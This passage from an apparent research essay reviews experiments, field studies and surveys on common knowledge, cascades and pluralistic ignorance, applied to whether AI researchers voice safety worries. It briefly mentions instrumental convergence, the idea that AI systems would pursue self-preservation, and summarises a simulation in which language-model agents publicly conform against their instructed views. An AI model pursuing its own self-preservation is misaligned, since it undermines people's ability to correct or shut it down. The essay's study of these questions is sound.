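But almost anyone would hesitate over the question, because answering it means identifying the least impressive thing they are very sure about, the point where their confidence begins to drop. A builder can be certain that a cathedral will take decades and still struggle to name the smallest part that won't be finished in two years.

The silence suggests, at most, that the panelists' confidence was shallow. Written forecasts from each panelist before the session would have shown more, including the views of the two who had stayed quiet earlier.

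### Who knows the arguments

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of one such concept, instrumental convergence, which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Another concept was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

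The survey answers fit reputational herding poorly. The survey collected no personal information, so the calm respondents had little reason to pretend. People who secretly feared AI would also probably have read about the risk. The answers fit an information cascade better, since anyone who relies on colleagues' judgment has little reason to study the question. But experts who are simply unconvinced would give the same answers.

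Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The data only weakly support this:

- The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.
- Worry may lead people to read about safety, instead of the other way round.
- About one respondent in ten was a safety researcher. These people knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.
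- Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been likelier to do so.

Field also gave respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. The warnings should have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, or if respondents were in a fragile cascade. But only 87 people got past the readings, and a short argument is not much like new evidence.

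Some skeptics also gave reasons of their own. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and another objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph. They may be wrong, but they don't sound like people hiding a worry or copying others.

### Herding toward alarm

Both models apply equally to alarm and calm. If the first two researchers act, the third acts too, whatever the third's own evidence. If the first expert on a panel predicts disaster, the second has the same reason to agree as if the forecast had been reassuring.

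Some groups may now work this way. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", so people can lose standing for seeming either too worried or not worried enough. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Most of this gap may exist because worried people choose to work on safety. But a junior researcher who joins such a group and comes to doubt the danger has an obvious reason to keep quiet, especially if the group's best-known members are the most alarmed. A safety team that wanted to know what its newest members really thought could ask them first, as the Sanhedrin did.

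## Laboratory experiments on common knowledge and tipping

People in a group may stay silent because they fear embarrassment, copy each other or are truly unsure, and watching a real group rarely shows which of these is the cause. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people the same fact in different ways and see whether they act differently.

### The butcher and the baker

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker did this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. The baker always knew that hot dogs were fetching a good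 price that day. What varied was what the two knew about each other:

1. A messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no reason to think the butcher knew it.
2. The messenger told both of them, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
3. The butcher did know that the baker knew, but did not know that the baker was aware of this.
4. A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

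Thomas gave the results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 15% of people tried to work together when only they had heard the price, about 50% when the knowledge was shared but not common, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report of a talk by Pinker, gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

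The loudspeaker announcement gave the baker no new information about the price of hot dogs, yet it raised the share of people who took the risk by about 35 percentage points compared with shared knowledge. It should have made no difference if people responded only to evidence about the payoffs. This is good evidence that announcing a fact publicly can change what people do even if they already know it.

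However, a baker who guesses wrong in the game loses a little money and faces no embarrassment. So the result supports the permission view's claim that people wait until they can predict one another, but it does not test the claim that they are afraid of looking foolish.

People also behaved differently from the players in game theory. In the second condition, the butcher is in the same position as someone who alone has heard the price, and most people in that position played safe. So a baker who thought this through would make dinner rolls, but about half took the risk. Thomas also said that changing the payouts hardly affected the 15%, although people who weigh the odds should demand more certainty when acting alone costs more.

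De Freitas and colleagues point out that such results don't prove that people reason about one another's beliefs. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without reasoning about what other corals know, and a loudspeaker might likewise prompt people to coordinate without such reasoning. The effect would then be closer to habit than to the reasoning in the models.

Another study by Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker did involve embarrassment. As the Association for Psychological Science describes it, participants sang Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" for judges whom they could see on a video feed. All the singers believed that the judges were watching, but those who thought the judges knew the singers could see them were much more embarrassed than those who thought the judges did not know.

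Common knowledge can therefore make embarrassment worse. Although leaving a smoky room is easier when it is common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, someone who runs from what turns out to be steam is more embarrassed if that is common knowledge, because they can't pretend that nobody noticed.

### Coffee before nine

In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, no number of private confirmations is enough for two people to act together. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested whether people behave this way in a game with a similar structure.

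Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen for coffee, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether the colleague came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00, so the office is safer. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time for coffee, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and gone to the office for that reason, so the office is safer at 8:40 too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier time back to 8:10, so the only plan that can never fail is to skip coffee every day.

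Hardly anyone followed this plan. Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online and gave each a $10 bonus, from which they deducted penalties over ten rounds. Players lost up to $9.21 each time they failed to meet, depending on how confident they had been. Two players who always went confidently to their offices would have kept $9.80 each, but the average player kept $2.36. Two groups of students brought the total to 802 participants. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Players did not learn to stay away after losing money. When asked afterwards what arrival time would make the canteen safe, fewer than 4% correctly answered that no time would.

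So people don't need anything like an endless chain of knowledge before they act together. This weakens the claim that only an alarm can get people to act, because someone might speak after hearing just a few rumors that colleagues are worried. The results also suggest that some people will speak too soon. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met for coffee more than 80% of the time, while almost half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 failed to coordinate.

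Most canteen players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, even though they could not be sure their colleague knew that both were in time. Far fewer bakers took the risk of working with the butcher when they could not count on the butcher knowing the price. This is possibly because having coffee together seems normal, while in the market working alone does. If so, people may need a much stronger signal to depart from a routine than to continue one, and raising a concern about AI at work usually means departing from one.

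### When one volunteer is enough

The butcher and the baker need each other, so their actions are strategic complements. In an emergency where one person's help is enough, actions are substitutes, and the same announcement can have the opposite effect. Thomas, Julian De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker studied this case through three experiments with groups of two or five in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016).

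*The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 online participants imagined renting market stalls and earning $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one merchant to fetch supplies. Whoever helped lost half of that day's earnings, but if nobody did, every merchant paid a $1 fine. The researchers varied who knew that help was needed and who knew that others knew.

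Suppose everyone has heard a loudspeaker ask for help, and each merchant helps with probability p. A helper ends the day with $0.50. A merchant who does not help ends it with $1 if someone else does and with nothing otherwise. In a group of n merchants, helping and not helping are equally good when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5

In theory, a self-interested player helps 50% of the time in a pair and about 16% of the time in a group of five, so the chance that nobody helps rises from 25% to 42%. In the experiment, people were also less likely to help after the loudspeaker message in groups of five than in pairs.

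When knowledge was only partly shared, helping rose and fell with each added level of knowledge. Participants were more likely to help if they thought only they knew of the problem. If another merchant also knew but believed that nobody else did, participants could expect that merchant to help, and they helped less. If the other merchant knew that the participant knew, but thought the participant was unaware that anyone else did, the merchant could do nothing and expect the participant to help, so the participant again had a reason to help.

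| What you know | Butcher and baker | Market stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Only you have heard | Usually work alone | More likely to help |
| The other has heard, but doesn't know that you have | About half take the risk | Less likely to help |
| Everyone has heard the loudspeaker | Usually work together | Less likely to help in a larger group |

Jarrett reports that the researchers suggest people asking for help by email should choose carefully between "cc", which shows recipients who else got the message, and "bcc", which hides it. Someone warning colleagues about an AI system has the same choice. They should use "bcc" if one report to a regulator would be enough, and "cc" if people will report the problem only with others' backing.

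Unlike these merchants, online workers did not respond to team size in a field experiment by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022). *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* reports that the experiment, with more than 2,000 workers, found no effect of team size on willingness to volunteer, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The strategic account might hold mainly where people have just read the payoffs and are thinking about what others will do.

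Solving some problems takes several volunteers but not everyone. *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) studied such cases in three preregistered experiments with 5,580 people. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) describes the first, in which the experimenters put people in groups of six and gave each person 30 cents to keep or contribute. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and split it among all six. Otherwise the contributors lost their money.

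When all six people must contribute, each turns 30 cents into 60 if the other five also contribute, so contributing pays if the chance of that is above one half. When only four are needed, contributing earns 10 cents if exactly three others contribute and loses 20 or 30 cents otherwise. The first version resembles the butcher and the baker, and the second is more like the market stalls.

Deutchman and colleagues found that people were more likely to contribute when the required number was common knowledge than when they alone knew it for certain. Common knowledge seemed to work by making people expect more contributors and be surer of that expectation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because people in the first experiment predicted what others would do only after making their own choice, and some may have made predictions that justified it.

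### How much people follow a public signal

In the global games model, slightly inaccurate private information leads to a single outcome, while common knowledge allows several. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this prediction in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Participants repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others also chose it. In some sessions everyone saw exactly how much the risky option was worth, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate.

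In both kinds of session, most people took the risk whenever the value they saw was above some cutoff. Public information led groups to take the risk somewhat more often, as the permission view expects, but it did not make their behavior noticeably harder to predict. It therefore made less difference than the theory might suggest, since the theory predicts one outcome with private information and several with public information. With accurate private impressions and some practice, groups achieved much of the same coordination without public information.

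Morris and Shin worried that people give a public signal too much weight because they expect others to follow it. Camille Cornand and Heinemann measured how much weight people give to public and private signals in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014). Each participant had one signal of each kind and wanted to be close both to the truth and to the other participants. Participants relied more on the public signal than on the private one, but less than the theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann's explanation was that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead about one another.

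In the earlier example with α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.8, if someone wanted to match the others but assumed that the others ignored one another, they would give the public report a weight of 0.33, below the equilibrium weight of 0.56. If everyone reasoned this way, the expected loss would be 0.22, compared with 0.25 without a report. So the same weak report that harms people who reason perfectly can help people who think only one step ahead.

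Public choices can also mislead people who have no reason to match each other. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly picked one of two urns. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". Students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing a guess about which urn it came from. They earned $2 for a correct guess, whatever the others guessed. In 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made a cascade possible, students followed the earlier guesses even when their own ball pointed to the other urn. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

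The students copied others without any reason to fear disapproval, as the evidence view supposes people did in the smoke-filled room. But the students knew exactly how reliable a ball was as evidence. Someone who sees white vapor, or a surprising result from an AI system, doesn't know how reliable that evidence is, and might trust other people's reactions more or less than the students did.

### Leaving an established norm

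A small group that refuses to conform can sometimes change what everyone else does. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, paired members saw a picture of a face, suggested a name for it and earned money if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters started using a different one and stuck to it.

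When confederates made up less than about 25% of the group, the group kept the old name. In groups where they reached that share, 72% to 100% of the members adopted the new name. In one case, a group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than a group that kept the old one.

This result does not show that a quarter of AI researchers could change their field by speaking up. Nobody in the experiment had a private opinion about the names, so the confederates revealed no hidden support. They also lost nothing by holding out, whereas a real dissenter may lose a promotion. In Centola and colleagues' model, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people remember, so even for names it is not always 25%.

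In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler more directly studied the problem of a norm that people would like to abandon. They let a group settle on one of two choices, then gradually changed the payoffs so that members came to prefer the other. But anyone who switched before the rest paid a penalty for being different.

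Many groups stayed with the old choice after it had become bad for them. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon it. Such models are much less accurate outside the laboratory, where nobody can set people's preferences and penalties in advance. When the groups could choose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high and often kept the old choice. The people who switched first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

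An intervention that gave members a common understanding of the benefits of change freed most groups. This supports the permission view more directly than the butcher and baker do, because people here faced a penalty for deviating from the group and a public signal helped them overcome it. However, the penalty was a deduction from their earnings rather than a colleague's contempt. The intervention also showed people what others wanted as well as making it public, so private messages might have had some of the same effect.

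### Language models in a meeting

Researchers now use groups of AI agents to simulate human societies. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested whether such agents show pluralistic ignorance. In each simulated meeting, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The instructions gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. YS ran 100 scenarios with each of eight language models.

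Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not voice their opposition in the meeting. YS counted neutral remarks as conformity and scored the statements by looking for keywords, a method that agreed with human judgments 82% of the time. After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents running on three of the models what share of the group opposed the policy. The true share was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7.

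All three averages are too low, but an estimate of 66% still puts opponents in the majority, so it does not count as pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. Among GPT-4o agents, 58% thought fewer than half the group opposed the policy. The figure for Kimi is 0.1%, which must be a mistake, because Kimi's average could not be 42% if nearly every estimate was 50% or more.

The opponents' instructions also told them that others seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in. When YS removed both statements in a separate test, between 52% and 92% of opponents still conformed, so those instructions don't fully explain the models' silence. But that test measured only what agents said, and the low estimates of what the group believed may partly reflect the instructions.

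YS then had one participant voice serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them. This led to a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o and in none with Kimi. When the speaker claimed to have talked privately with several people who agreed, GPT-4o's figure rose to 64%. But when the speaker announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition, the figure fell to 25%. On a simple version of the permission view, the poll should have worked best.

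The study shows that a group of language models can keep expressing agreement that conflicts with the opinions in their instructions, and that the result depends heavily on the choice of model. This is a warning to anyone who uses such agents to predict how a society will respond to a public signal. The study cannot show how common pluralistic ignorance is among people or how easily they escape it. YS ran no matching human groups, and the agents had no jobs or friendships to lose. The agents were also trained on human writing, which includes many stories about meetings where nobody speaks up.

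### Small stakes and strangers

Participants in most of the human experiments risked only a few dollars, and within that range the amount seems to matter little. The students in Bolander and colleagues' canteen game knew they would receive no money, yet they behaved much like the online players who could lose $10. People who could lose a career might not behave the same way.

Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. Strangers on the internet can't humiliate each other or hold a grudge, so the experiments may understate how much people need a public signal before they speak. But strangers also have no loyalty to one another and no shared past to help them guess what the other will do, so the experiments may overstate that need for colleagues who have worked together for years.

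Once the loudspeaker has announced the price of hot dogs, the players, a butcher and a baker, also agree on what they stand to gain. But two researchers who hear the same public warning about AI may still disagree about whether the danger is real and whether stopping work would reduce it, and each may be unsure what the other has concluded.

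## Field studies of broadcasts, protests and public events

In the hot-dog market, everyone knew what the loudspeaker message meant and what to do about it. Ceremonies, broadcasts and protests are harder to study because they reach only some people, they carry arguments as well as publicity, and the people who attend differ from those who stay at home. A few researchers have found ways around these problems.

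### Ceremonies and Super Bowl commercials

Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that public ceremonies create common knowledge. Everyone at a coronation has already heard who the new king is, but the ceremony lets each person see that everyone else has seen him crowned. This matters if people obey a ruler mainly because they expect others to. Chwe explains the shape of some gathering places in the same way. In the kivas of the American Southwest, round ceremonial rooms, people faced inward, so each could see that the others were paying attention.

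Chwe's best-known example is the Super Bowl. Apple introduced the Macintosh with a commercial during the 1984 game. Unlike a battery, a computer is more useful if other people buy the same kind, so a buyer gains from knowing that millions of others saw the commercial too. Using data on American network television from the late 1980s, Chwe found that companies selling goods people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers and beer, tended to advertise on the most popular programs and paid more per viewer to do so. It is hard to see why these companies in particular would pay extra if commercials worked only by persuading each viewer separately.

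This is suggestive, but companies choose programs for many reasons. A brewer might buy time during the Super Bowl because beer drinkers watch football.

Steven Pinker's 2025 book on common knowledge, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, also discusses the cryptocurrency companies that advertised during the 2022 Super Bowl. Their commercials gave viewers little reason to buy except that other people were buying. One advertiser, the exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November. A shared audience can evidently help people act together whether or not the action is wise.

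### The same drama in private and in public

A better test gives people the same message in private and in public. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias 2019) did this in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. The message was a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The script said that the citizens of Quialana believe it is wrong to beat women, instead of calling it wrong directly.

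The town had a loudspeaker on the roof of its Town Hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes. Arias invited randomly chosen households within earshot to hear the drama broadcast together in a cafeteria, while the rest could hear it from wherever they were. Randomly chosen households out of earshot got the drama on a CD, and the rest got nothing. The people who delivered the CDs hinted to each household that it might be the only one to receive a copy.

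Interviewers surveyed 340 people over the next few days. The table compares each group with the people who got nothing:

| | Thinks the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Would step in or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife | Signed a petition for a support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the meeting | +0.63 standard deviations | +14 points | +16 points |
| Loudspeaker only | +0.43 standard deviations | +10 points | +1 point |
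| CD at home | −0.14 standard deviations | −4 points | −3 points |

None of the CD results differs reliably from zero. If the drama had worked by persuading individuals, the CD should have done roughly as well as the loudspeaker. People who listened to the CD even heard what their neighbors believed, yet their estimate of their neighbors' views did not rise. This fits the permission view much better than the evidence view.

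There are several reasons for caution:

- Hills decided who could hear the loudspeaker. Arias found that the two parts of town had similar people and housing, but the comparison between public and private listening was not randomized.
- Only 59 people in the survey came from CD households. On an index combining all the outcomes, the estimates were −0.12 for the CD and +0.19 for the loudspeaker alone, but the margin of error for the CD stretches to about +0.23.
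- A broadcast from the Town Hall may sound like official approval, so authority could explain part of the difference.
- CD listeners thought they might be alone in hearing the drama. They were in the position of the baker who alone has heard the price, and not of Ana after she has read the email. So the study doesn't show how much common knowledge adds once people know that others have heard the message.

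Arias also acknowledged that people may have told interviewers what they thought others wanted to hear, without behaving differently at home. That would matter a great deal to a campaign against violence, but less to the permission view, which is partly about what people feel free to say.

In one unfavorable result, people invited to the meeting were 0.42 standard deviations more pessimistic than CD listeners about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggested that the broadcast had made it common knowledge how widespread the violence was, without giving listeners a way to act on it, such as a telephone number to call. Alternatively, people may have expected more women to speak out and some men to react violently.

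Publicity can also strengthen the norm that a campaign wants to change. For *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (2026), Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen gave radios to 1,600 women in Burkina Faso who had had no access to mass media. In areas with ordinary programming, a radio reduced contraceptive use by 14% and reinforced traditional gender norms. In areas where the local station also ran a family planning campaign, a radio increased contraceptive use. The experiment does not separate persuasion from common knowledge, but it shows that what a station broadcasts can matter more than how publicly it is heard.

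### Mondays in Leipzig

A protest also shows how many people are willing to turn up. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. She interpreted them as a cascade that publicly revealed hidden information about how bad the communist regime was.

The argument is roughly that each citizen knows something about the regime from personal experience, but not what others have experienced. Marching is unpleasant and possibly dangerous, so people march only if their experience has been bad enough. Others learn little from a crowd of well-known dissidents, who would have come anyway. But if the crowd is larger than expected, they can infer that many ordinary people have had bad experiences too, and someone who had thought the regime tolerable has reason to reconsider.

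Kuran explained the same events by arguing that people who already disliked the regime discovered that others did too. In Lohmann's account, the crowds also changed what people thought of the regime itself, because people took others' decision to protest as evidence about it.

The marches probably also taught people how dangerous it was to march. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass, so joining the next march must have looked safer. Lohmann noted that a more complex model would let people judge how repressive the regime was from their encounters with the police. One march could therefore change people's opinion of the regime, their beliefs about each other and the penalty they expected at the same time.

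That makes Leipzig a poor test of one view against the other. Lohmann's account fits the demonstrations' slow decline once they had little left to reveal, but they might also have declined because the marchers had got much of what they wanted. There is no comparison case in which people learned about one another without also learning about the regime.

Researchers were polling East Germans during these events, and in theory the results could have informed the public just as the crowds did. But Lohmann thought the polls had a negligible effect because most people were unaware of them.

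Leipzig also gave people an obvious time and place to act, since anyone there who wanted to protest knew to go on Monday. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his coauthors, whom Lohmann cites, considered it a perfect example of a focal point, a choice that people converge on without arranging it. The largest single demonstration of that autumn was in East Berlin, but Leipzig had the highest turnout over time and relative to its population.

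### Rain on Tax Day

Large protests happen where people are already angry, so it is hard to tell whether a protest changed anything. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to solve this problem. On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns are due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. Only some counties had rain that day. After allowing for how likely rain was in each place at that time of year, they could treat which counties got rain as random.

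Rain cut attendance by about half. The effects of that one day's weather were still visible a year and a half later, in the elections of November 2010:

- In dry counties, an extra 1% of the population voted Republican, which works out at about 12 extra votes for each extra protester.
- People in dry congressional districts were 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12%.
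- They were also 6 points more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000.
- Dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled the size of the local rally in 2010.

The estimated effect on votes is uncertain. When Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other April days from earlier years, which could not have affected the rallies, about 9% of those days produced an estimated effect on the Republican vote at least as large, in either direction. For all the outcomes combined, the share was about 3%. Rain also reduced local newspaper coverage of the movement that week by 20% to 25%, so some of the effect may have come from press coverage rather than rally attendance.

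Madestam and colleagues used these results to test Lohmann's theory. Rain is unrelated to how many people want lower taxes, so a member of Congress who sees a small rally on a wet day should allow for the weather, and rain should have no effect on policy. If politicians failed to allow for it, or never heard about the small rallies, their mistake should have shrunk as they learned more about local opinion. Instead, the gap in voting records between members from wet and dry districts was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009. So the rallies must have done more than inform politicians of what people already thought.

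This is also a problem for a simple version of the permission view, in which the crowd again reveals opinions that people already hold. Some people who told a pollster in 2010 that they supported the Tea Party may have agreed with it all along and only then felt able to say so. But the shift on taxes looks more like persuasion. Anyone in the country could also learn from the national news that hundreds of thousands of people had rallied. If that knowledge were what mattered, the weather in one county should have made little difference there.

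Madestam and colleagues thought personal contact was a more likely explanation. They cite interviews by Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that people who first met at rallies often started local Tea Party groups, which met regularly and kept the movement going. The rallies also seem to have produced more organizers, more donations and perhaps a habit of protesting. A public event can therefore have lasting effects by introducing people to each other, even if it doesn't give them evidence about the issue or make them feel freer to speak about it.

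### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 1,234 students at a university in Hong Kong, those who learned that others would act were less willing to act themselves, the opposite of what the permission view predicts.

Every year on July 1, opponents of the Chinese Communist Party marched through the city. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students whether they planned to go and paid them for accurate guesses about what percentage of the other students did. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Compared with students who were not told, those who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.

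Two weeks after the march, the students reported whether they had gone. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| Student's original guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. The whole result depends on 37 marchers, and the fall in the top row is only marginally significant. But two obvious sources of error would have biased the result in the opposite direction, since students who took a popular march to be worthwhile, or who wanted to please the researchers, should have been more likely to go after hearing that many others planned to.

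Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations. One more person isn't needed at a march that is already big enough. Students also thought that larger marches, though more likely to succeed, were more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And going to a small march shows more commitment than going to a large one, which may appeal to people who want to show their friends how committed they are.

The experiment counts against the assumption that protests always have strategic complements, but is a less direct test of the permission view. The students read the 17% figure individually, in an online survey, so it did not become common knowledge. They were also hiding little dissent. Asked directly, 92% said they had an unfavorable view of the Communist Party, and a method that concealed each person's answer gave almost the same figure. The exception was violence in pursuit of political rights,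 which 22% supported when asked directly and about 39% when their answers were concealed. A public signal might have led more students to voice that support, but few needed permission to join a peaceful and largely tolerated march.

Expecting a crowd may also affect people differently from having been in one. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Someone might therefore stay home because they expect a march to be large, but start attending regularly after going to one.

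### What a public event needs

Taken together, these cases suggest some conditions under which a public event gets people to act, though so few cases cannot establish them.

**People need to know that others have received the message.** A loud broadcast does not guarantee this. Arias worried that someone living near the Town Hall might hear the drama clearly and still assume that few neighbors could. The meeting removed that doubt, and people invited to it were more likely to sign the petition than people who could only hear the loudspeaker. Only about a quarter of the invited households went, so the invitation itself may explain much of the difference, because it told people that others would be listening.

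People who see a public signal need to agree on what it means. Nobody in Leipzig could mistake a Monday march for support of the government, but people can disagree about what a worrying test result from an AI system shows.

**People who learn that others share their concern also need to know what to do next.** In Leipzig they could join the protest every Monday, and after a Tea Party rally they could join a local group. The drama in Quialana ended without suggesting any action, and its public listeners became more pessimistic. Yet when an interviewer offered a petition, people invited to the meeting were more willing than anyone else to sign it. They seem to have been willing to act once they had something to do. A worried AI researcher who discovers that colleagues are worried too may have no petition to sign or regular protest to join.

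**One person's action must make the next person's more worthwhile.** The Hong Kong march was public, its meaning was clear and everyone knew the date, but these students had less incentive to go when they expected a bigger crowd. Cantoni and colleagues think this effect is most likely in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. They expect each person's participation to encourage others more in a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or crush the opposition. Leipzig in October 1989 was closer to this second case. Speaking up about AI could resemble either one, depending on whether people need others to speak up with them or can leave it to others.

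## Surveys of pluralistic ignorance and trials that correct it

A march or a broadcast can reveal hidden agreement only if people have misjudged one another's views. Surveys can check this by comparing people's own views with their guesses about everyone else's. *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a Reed College web page about surveys by the college's psychology students, notes that the comparison needs a sample that represents the whole group.

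Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport first used the term "pluralistic ignorance" in print in 1931, in a book about student attitudes at Syracuse University. The best-known modern study is also about students.

### Drinking at Princeton

For *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. In both of their surveys, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. The second survey also asked about friends and varied which question came first. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which recreates the study with AI agents as participants, lists 132 students in the first survey and 242 in the second.

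Prentice later asked new students the same questions in their first weeks at Princeton. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports the answers of 143 of them on a scale from 1 to 11. On average, they rated their own comfort at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76.

So they overestimated one another's comfort by about 0.8 points. Both numbers are above 6, the middle of the scale, which means the typical student was fairly comfortable and knew that others were too. They were wrong only about how comfortable the others were, which isn't pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

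Schroeder and Prentice describe an earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz, in which students chose one of five statements about drinking to represent their own view and one to represent the general attitude on campus. Almost two-thirds said their own view was that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% thought one of those two represented the campus.

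The usual explanation is that guests at a party can see heavy drinking but not each other's misgivings. However, people also like to think of themselves as more sensible than their peers, and may want a researcher to think so too. In that case, the students' guesses about others could be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves.

Prentice and Miller followed some students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly thought was the norm, while the women's did not. This is some evidence for Kuran's idea that a view people hide for long enough can disappear. In another survey, of 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs, those who felt more out of step with others took less action and felt more alienated. The permission view predicts this, but alienated students might also be more inclined to think nobody agrees with them.

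### How common the mistake is

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that asked people outside the laboratory about other people's opinions, behavior or characteristics. The papers cover 434 beliefs, including politicians' beliefs about voters. The review counted a guess as correct if it came within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, a majority of respondents guessed correctly for only 20% of the beliefs. The errors also tended to go in one direction. In almost half the cases, people on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by more than 2.5 to 1.

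Researchers may prefer to study beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and journals may prefer to publish them, so the review probably overstates how badly people judge others. Most of the beliefs it covers also have little to do with people hiding their opinions. For example, concealment doesn't explain why Americans who overestimate the number of immigrants outnumber those who underestimate it by more than eleven to one.

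Two of the review's findings make pluralistic ignorance less likely among colleagues:

- People judge their own group more accurately than they judge outsiders. Democrats, for example, were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Most of this evidence comes from American party politics.
- People show the false consensus effect when they judge their own group, but not when they judge outsiders. Among students asked to give to a charitable fund, a student's own donation had a correlation of 0.38 with the share of other students they thought had donated. A worried person should therefore be inclined to think that colleagues are worried too.

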